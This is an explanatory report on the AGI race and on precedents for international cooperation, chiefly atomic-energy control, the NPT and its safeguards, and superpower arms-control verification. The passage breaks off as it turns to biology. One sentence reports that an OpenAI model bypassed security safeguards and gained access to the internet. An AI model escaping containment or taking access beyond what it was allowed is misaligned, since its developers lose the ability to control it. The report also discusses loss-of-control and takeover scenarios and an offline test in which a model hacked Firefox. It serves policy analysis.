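# International precedents for cooperation on AI, and what would count as a good-enough outcome of an AGI race

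## What is the AGI race, and whom does it affect?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The AGI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build it first. Each competitor fears the consequences of coming second. A few companies in the United States and China lead the race. Almost every other country has no leading developer of its own but will still be affected by what these companies build.

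States have faced similar problems with nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases. Each gave some countries a reason to press ahead while others bore part of the danger. In each case, governments tried to write agreements under which rivals accepted limits and other countries got something in return. Those agreements are the closest thing we have to evidence about what might work for AI. The aim here is a good-enough outcome, meaning one that meets a stated minimum for every affected group, whether or not a better one is possible.

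### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research group's sketch of a project run by several governments, reserves the term for AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than the human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) uses a less demanding concept, "transformative AI", which is roughly AGI whose full deployment could have profound effects across the economy, the labour market and national security.

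Suppose a system handles most office work to a professional standard but matches the best specialists only at a higher price than they charge. It could upend the labour market, which would make it AGI by Bostrom's definition, but it would not meet Forethought's. The difference would matter in a treaty. Forethought's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, and has an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. A government satisfied with its share of the interim votes would have a strong incentive to argue that AGI had not arrived.

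Current systems do not seem to meet the higher bar. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October, it concluded that AI could not yet automate Epoch, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because a system that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then build a better one again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how fast it would be. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence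 within one year at perhaps one in three on the current trajectory. That is one expert's judgement, but even a much smaller chance would mean that governments might have little time for diplomacy.

### Who is racing, and how close they stand

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the AGI race. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from all three within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three of Google's Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In China, by contrast, Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of developers, including large firms such as Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max the same month, and start-ups such as DeepSeek.

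The margins between the leading American companies are thin. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single capability score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 26 November, the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October.

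Chinese developers are further behind. On a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap exists because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts with Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, then adds two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house before release.

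A seven-month lead is surprisingly small given the hardware. The top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the think tank IFP that such an advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for that second figure is scarce, but subtracting it from the first leaves a lead close to the one Epoch observes.

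The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, are still racing, but they have recently begun to slow down for short periods. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the main training run for its next model until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

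Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian rivals. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, which leaves no point at which anyone in the race can slow down.

ChinaTalk is more hopeful. If American companies hold new models back for six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the gap may barely change. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. The two positions are compatible, because a country might be able to slow down for some months without losing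 its place and still not reduce the risk enough.

### What each group can gain, lose and do

The leader is two parties, a company and its host government. The company stands to make a lot of money. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and its market value at about $1.2 trillion. The company also decides what its models may do, who can use them and at what price. But it can lose its lead. Amodei has said that holding back one model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 probably used up a good part of Anthropic's lead of several months. The company can also lose its independence. Bostrom points out that the host government can forbid a development or product and, unless it binds itself in advance, can take over the firm. Washington wants a dominant position in the economy and in defence, and fears that Beijing will achieve it first.

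The leader's rivals include the American companies just behind it, but China is the rival that shapes policy. Following closely takes few resources, and overtaking the leader would reverse their positions. A rival that falls too far behind could be permanently subordinated to whoever controls superintelligence. One of China's strengths is talent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there. Most Chinese AI companies also publish open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model, which nobody can recall after release.

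China's weak point is hardware. Stewart (2026), summarising Epoch's research in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions to chip supply. All this leaves China better placed to spoil an American slowdown than to win the race outright, at least for now.

The race also affects people outside the United States and China. By Bostrom's figures, the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population and 26% of its economic output, so an AGI project owned by the American state would leave out more than 95% of humanity. China has roughly another sixth of the world's people, so nearly four in five people live in neither country. They could gain a great deal from AI, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. They could also have to buy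 essential services from a foreign monopoly on whatever terms it sets, or lose the practical ability to govern themselves.

The race already affects some of these countries. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia were left with spare capacity after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms.

Non-racing countries have more power than their absence from the rankings suggests, though a few of them hold most of it. Forethought names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the supply of advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures them. Such countries could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell to China instead. Others could close their markets to AI products, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or start a joint project of their own. Bostrom adds quieter channels:

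- buying shares in the AGI companies, which brings votes and a cut of the profits;
- regulating AI products at home and shutting out firms that do not comply;
- hosting data centres, which a government could seize as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

Non-racing countries also outnumber the racers in international bodies. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the non-racing countries could pass any resolution there. But the Assembly cannot compel the racers to do anything, and the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council.

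Forethought admits that its stronger threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but argues that they would look different to a country that believed AGI was close. That may be true, but closed markets and embargoes hurt a company that needs customers and more chips, and they lose much of their force once the leader has systems that can run most of an economy and design their own supply chain. Countries would have to use their leverage before AGI arrives, when their governments are least sure that they need to. Poorer countries outside the chip trade have little leverage at any stage.

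### Why the outcome is everyone's business

OpenAI, one of the companies in the race, has a chief executive who acknowledges the dangers. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in Free Press Journal, reports that in September Sam Altman described two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, and power could concentrate in a single person or company.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop it. Misuse means that the system obeys a user who wants to do harm. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that both risks depend on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people keep control of the model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can inspect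 its workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei means this as encouragement, but it is less encouraging for someone in Nairobi or Lima, because a few companies abroad are making all of those choices.

The harm would also cross borders. Epoch tested whether GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. In an offline test environment, the model broke into six recent versions without human input, for about $1,000 each. It produced web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome and attacked no real users. But Firefox has more than 200 million users, and anyone can download the model.

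Concentration of power is a danger even if the technology works perfectly. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) sets out the argument. Someone has to decide which instructions and values an AGI will follow, and by default that is whoever governs the project. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence, the project would have enough of an advantage to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. For a time, the project would decide what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

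The argument depends on one project alone making very fast progress for a long time, and MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether that will happen. Two companies are currently level in the lead and a third is not far behind, which is some evidence against the argument. But a lead of a few months would matter far more if a few months were enough to reach superintelligence.

A state project would not guarantee that state's citizens control over AGI either. Bostrom recalls that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, and support this with a toy calculation. If any one democratic leader had a 20% chance of trying to seize the project, but four leaders had to conspire to do it, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation treats the four leaders as independent. Political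 moods cross borders, so the true figure would be higher, but the coalition would still provide some protection.

The remedies for the two dangers conflict. Forethought favors a single project with at least a temporary monopoly, because a developer without close competitors has time to stop and check its work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Both arguments have merit, and people outside the race have reason to fear both a reckless race and a careful monopoly.

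### What outsiders would need to know and receive

Any agreement to manage these dangers faces a problem of trust, so it needs verification, which means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a party does what it promised. Anthropic's delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company did mention a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blogger therefore believes that the schedule did change, but foreign governments would want firmer proof.

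Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. A lab free-rides when it trains on a competitor's outputs, and a state would free-ride if it welcomed everyone else's slowdown while keeping its own labs running at full speed.

Benefit-sharing means giving others income, access, technology or ownership from a development they did not carry out. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the racers have a selfish reason to do this. A country that expects to end up under someone else's superintelligence may steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. They therefore want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. Money alone would not calm a government that expected to lose its independence, while a country that had just lost its export industries would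 need more than a promise of independence. What would the leader, its rivals and the non-racing countries each need to receive, and be assured of, to accept the result?

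## Why did international control of atomic energy fail, and what bargain replaced it?

Governments faced a version of this problem in 1945. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union wanted one, and everyone else would suffer if the two fought a nuclear war. For about a year, American officials seriously considered handing the technology to an international body. The attempt failed, and over the next two decades governments settled for a more modest bargain. Most countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, inspections of their neighbours and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament.

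### The plans of 1945 and 1946

A simple ban was unattractive because many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how officials tried to control the danger without losing the benefits.

The State Department's Cohen-Pasvolsky plan of December 1945 relied on openness and inspection. A UN agency would first spread basic scientific knowledge. UN inspectors would then start work while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret production methods. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The plan closely followed a memorandum by Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, but it allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes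 took the plan to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the subject. The commission would answer to the Security Council on security matters, which preserved the Soviet veto.

In March 1946, consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. They believed inspection alone would fail, because an inspector who found a national uranium plant would still have to prove what it was for. They wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own all the raw material for atomic fuel and run every dangerous plant. Any mine or dangerous plant outside its control would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Countries could still run power stations and ordinary research under the authority's licence and inspection. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no single government could seize them all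 if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in phases, with the bombs last. The plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs, and it left the Security Council veto unchanged.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the new commission, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but left mining and refining to private companies. He wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters so that no great power could block a violator's punishment, which might include an atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would still give up its bombs only at the end.

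A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, and the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. No international body would own mines or plants. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would oversee compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would apply to everything.

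In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and within a decade it and the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

### Why support was wide but weak

The talks got surprisingly far. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapon could do, the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already building new international institutions. The scientists who had made the bomb campaigned for international control, and the press listened.

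But Zaidi and Dafoe find that the supporters wanted very different things. Some believed that an arms race would end in catastrophe. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Other officials expected the talks to fail and wanted Moscow to take the blame. Baruch thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and he preferred American dominance without a deal to a compromise. Such support disappeared quickly once negotiations became difficult. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw.

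Officials also felt little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that rivals could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so four years after Hiroshima. Groves could win arguments because he controlled the secret information. His confidence came partly from an American effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not discuss, so few people could check his reasoning.

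Secrecy also damaged trust more directly. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while Acheson's committee was at work, and public and official support for international control dropped sharply.

### Could a better plan have succeeded?

Some of the blame belongs to the negotiators. Byrnes shut sceptical congressmen out of policymaking and offended France by leaving it out of the Moscow talks. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more competent diplomacy would have produced an agreement.

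The order of the steps was a bigger problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium resources, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Meanwhile the United States would keep its bombs, factories and bombers. *Pravda* made much the same objection.

Even with a fairer schedule, inspection would have conflicted with Soviet security. American officials needed enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, but that access would have revealed targets for American bombers and let foreigners roam a closed police state. Zaidi and Dafoe struggle to imagine any scheme that could have satisfied the United States without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

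Many historians put more weight on Stalin himself, who was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. That may well be right, but there is less evidence from the Soviet side. Nobody ever offered Stalin a deal that would have left him as secure inside the agreement as outside it, so his refusal of Baruch's plan cannot show how he would have responded to a fair one.

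The two rival plans failed because neither met the participation condition, which is that each party must be at least as well off inside an agreement as outside it. Baruch's plan failed this condition for the Soviet Union, and Gromyko's failed it for the United States, which would have lost its bombs while the Red Army stayed in the middle of Europe. Both governments also thought they could manage without a deal, since the Americans expected to stay ahead and Stalin expected to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a balanced bargain would have been easier between countries of equal strength.

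Some people concluded that war was the remaining option. American generals, newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Truman did neither, partly because the public was tired of war and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. American planners also had very little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were, which a thorough inspection would have revealed.

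### The bargain that replaced it

By 1953, Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs, so it was too late to keep national governments from having their own. That December, President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan to the UN General Assembly, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Without having to disarm first, countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming.

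The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It never became much of a bank for nuclear material, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to sell or give reactors directly to other governments. Its statute gave it two lasting jobs, which were to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Governments would own the plants and inspectors would visit them, the arrangement Oppenheimer's group had rejected as too weak.

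The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain:

- **Renunciation (Articles I and II).** The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them. All other members promise not to build or acquire any.
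- **Safeguards (Article III).** Members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five have no such duty.
- **Technology (Article IV).** Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others with it promise to do so, with special regard for developing countries.
- **Disarmament (Article VI).** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.
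- **Exit (Article X).** A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Countries without the bomb, notably Mexico, had pressed for the articles on technology and disarmament. They also won a 25-year limit on the treaty, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. That gave them some leverage over the nuclear powers, but they surrendered it in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

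Besides technology, a country that renounced the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours had done the same. West Germany and Japan also had American military protection. The superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states to worry about. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in a 2025 study that appears in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. By then neither superpower was trying to deny the other the bomb.

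### How safeguards work

Safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For each area they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships out 480 and has 115 left. It should have 120, so 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. The operator may have stolen them, or they may be stuck in the pipes. They may also never have existed, because a 1% error in measuring the incoming plutonium would be 5 kilograms.

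The IAEA measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect that this much material has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
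| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors have more time when the material needs more work before it could go into a bomb. But the IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, much less than the one-month target for detection. The Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Safeguards can alert other governments and give them a chance to respond, but they cannot physically stop a country from making a bomb.

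Large reprocessing plants are especially difficult to safeguard. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% error in measuring that plutonium would be 70 kilograms, nearly nine significant quantities. Inspectors there depend on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring to compensate for measurement error.

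The system's worst failure was in Iraq, an NPT member. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it next door to buildings that the IAEA regularly visited. The agency had been checking what Iraq declared, so more accurate measurements would not have exposed the programme. In 1997, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that agree to it to provide more information and give inspectors access to more places. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, but other governments could not make it comply. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

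Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when their access ends, as happened in Iran. In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and five months later inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was.

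### Has the bargain held?

The treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than most people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built one.

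The treaty is one of several reasons that few countries have built nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, several countries capable of building them had American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Still, a common rule with inspections made it easier for a government to give up the bomb without worrying that its neighbour was about to build one.

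The bargain's promise of civilian nuclear technology may have undermined its goal of stopping the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, found that countries that received help were more likely to later start weapons programmes and acquire bombs, especially when they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. India, his clearest case, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

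Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow asked the same question about the IAEA's own aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Using records of the agency's technical cooperation since 1972, they separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) from other projects. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, even though the agency is also responsible for preventing their spread.

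Neither study can fully separate the effect of civilian help from the motive for seeking it, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for that help. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that civilian programmes give a country skills, but also attract scrutiny and give suppliers something to cut off. The results are more compatible than they first appear, because aid can make a bomb easier to build while dependence on foreign suppliers gives a government more to lose by building one. The type of technology and the supplier's ability to withdraw it therefore both matter a great deal.

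The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain least well. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2025 there were 12,241, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of the reduction came from deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and some countries are now expanding their arsenals.

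In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning all nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty has not eliminated any warheads, and its supporters did not expect it to do so quickly. It was partly a protest by countries that had for half a century kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had run out of ways to make the nuclear powers honor their promise to pursue disarmament.

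### How the superpowers learned to check each other

The United States and the Soviet Union took forty years to solve the inspection problem that had helped defeat Baruch's plan. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The two sides gave up on banning underground tests and in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

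Satellites made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible. It limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then continued the arms race by putting more warheads on each missile.

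On-site inspection began under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to open Soviet bases. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. START I followed in 1991, with large cuts and many more kinds of inspection.

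New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could cover them first, so the inspector learned the number without learning the design. This resolved the conflict between transparency and security, and it worked because the two sides had agreed on exactly what they needed to know.

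New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no reply (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to talk in the current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

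The United States wants a new agreement that includes China. *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China insists the other two make deep cuts first. China's objection resembles the Soviet one of 1946, since a limit at present levels would fix its arsenal at about an eighth the size of each rival's.

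At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised dialogue but set no timetable. The statement may still have some value. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that the 1985 original helped prepare for the INF Treaty two years later. But the American and Soviet governments already had arsenals of similar size and wanted to reduce them.

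The NPT is in trouble too. In May 2026, its review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping a sentence that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

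Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks such conferences should focus on other things. But the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said that members disagreed about more than one section. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also finds divisions over all three main parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The conference produced no final document, but the treaty remains in force and its members' duties have not changed. Yet two nuclear-armed states have now bombed another country's safeguarded nuclear sites, and other governments will consider that when deciding how much inspection and restraint are worth.

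### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. Some propose an AI version of the IAEA. In "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe suggests that countries regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence instead. In their version, a country that tried to dominate through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

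Critics think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and software is easy to hide. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1945 they had seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can retaliate after any attack. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a country might never feel it had enough.

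Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match. She argues that people can use it to describe strategic problems, to see which policies are unlikely to work, and to remember that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault, since any difference between AI and nuclear technology can be treated as another lesson. Her selection of works also favours the analogy, because she left out those that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no explicit recommendations. The 43 works she included therefore come mostly from people who already thought the comparison worth making.

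Controls on materials seem the most likely part of the nuclear system to work for AI, because advanced chips, like uranium, are physical objects that few countries can produce. But physics fixes the amount of plutonium in a bomb, so 8 kilograms has remained a usable threshold for decades. The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, so any fixed limit would soon be too high. Trained models are even harder to account for, because someone can copy one without removing anything from the original, and an inspector would find no shortage. Counting stock would therefore not be enough to inspect an AI company, though what inspectors could check there is a separate problem.

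The exchange at the centre of the NPT is also difficult to copy for AI. A power station needs fuel that is far from weapons-grade, and suppliers can keep the most dangerous steps to themselves or cut off deliveries. The same AI model may help both a hospital and an attacker, and a supplier cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. Fuhrmann's findings about civilian aid are therefore more worrying for AI than for nuclear power. A supplier that gave other countries access to a model on its own servers could at least withdraw that access.

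The political lessons carry over to AI better, because they depend less on the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. The temporary AGI monopoly that Forethought discusses could look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to the Soviet Union. If China had to open its data centres first while American companies kept their best models, it would have good reason to refuse.

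Secrecy might not protect the leader in the meantime. In his study of the Manhattan Project, Toby Ord describes how spies got past even the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that rivals would probably stay close behind an AGI project, leaving it little time for safety research. The leader could share safety methods with those rivals, but doing so would be delicate. Jeffrey Ding found that American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety needed more trust as the technology became more complex, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

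The timing of this precedent may be the hardest part to repeat. The NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers had large arsenals and neither could expect to disarm the other. On-site inspection of missiles took almost twenty more years. Governments working on AI have had no equivalent of Hiroshima to hurry them. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that a lasting bargain needs the major powers to agree first on what stability means, these governments have to reach that agreement before one side pulls decisively ahead.

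## What has biology shown about restraint and about sharing?

Nuclear diplomacy began after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, but biologists acted sooner. In 1974, the leading researchers in genetic engineering asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that had not yet hurt anyone, and they stopped. Governments did much worse with biological weapons, which they banned in 1972 with no means of checking on each other. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest such programme in history.

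Biology has also seen a long dispute over sharing. Vaccine makers need samples of dangerous viruses, which often appear first in countries that struggle to get the vaccine. For nearly twenty years, those countries have asked for a firm promise of something in return for the samples.

### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg asked other scientists, found that nobody could rule this out, and shelved the experiment.

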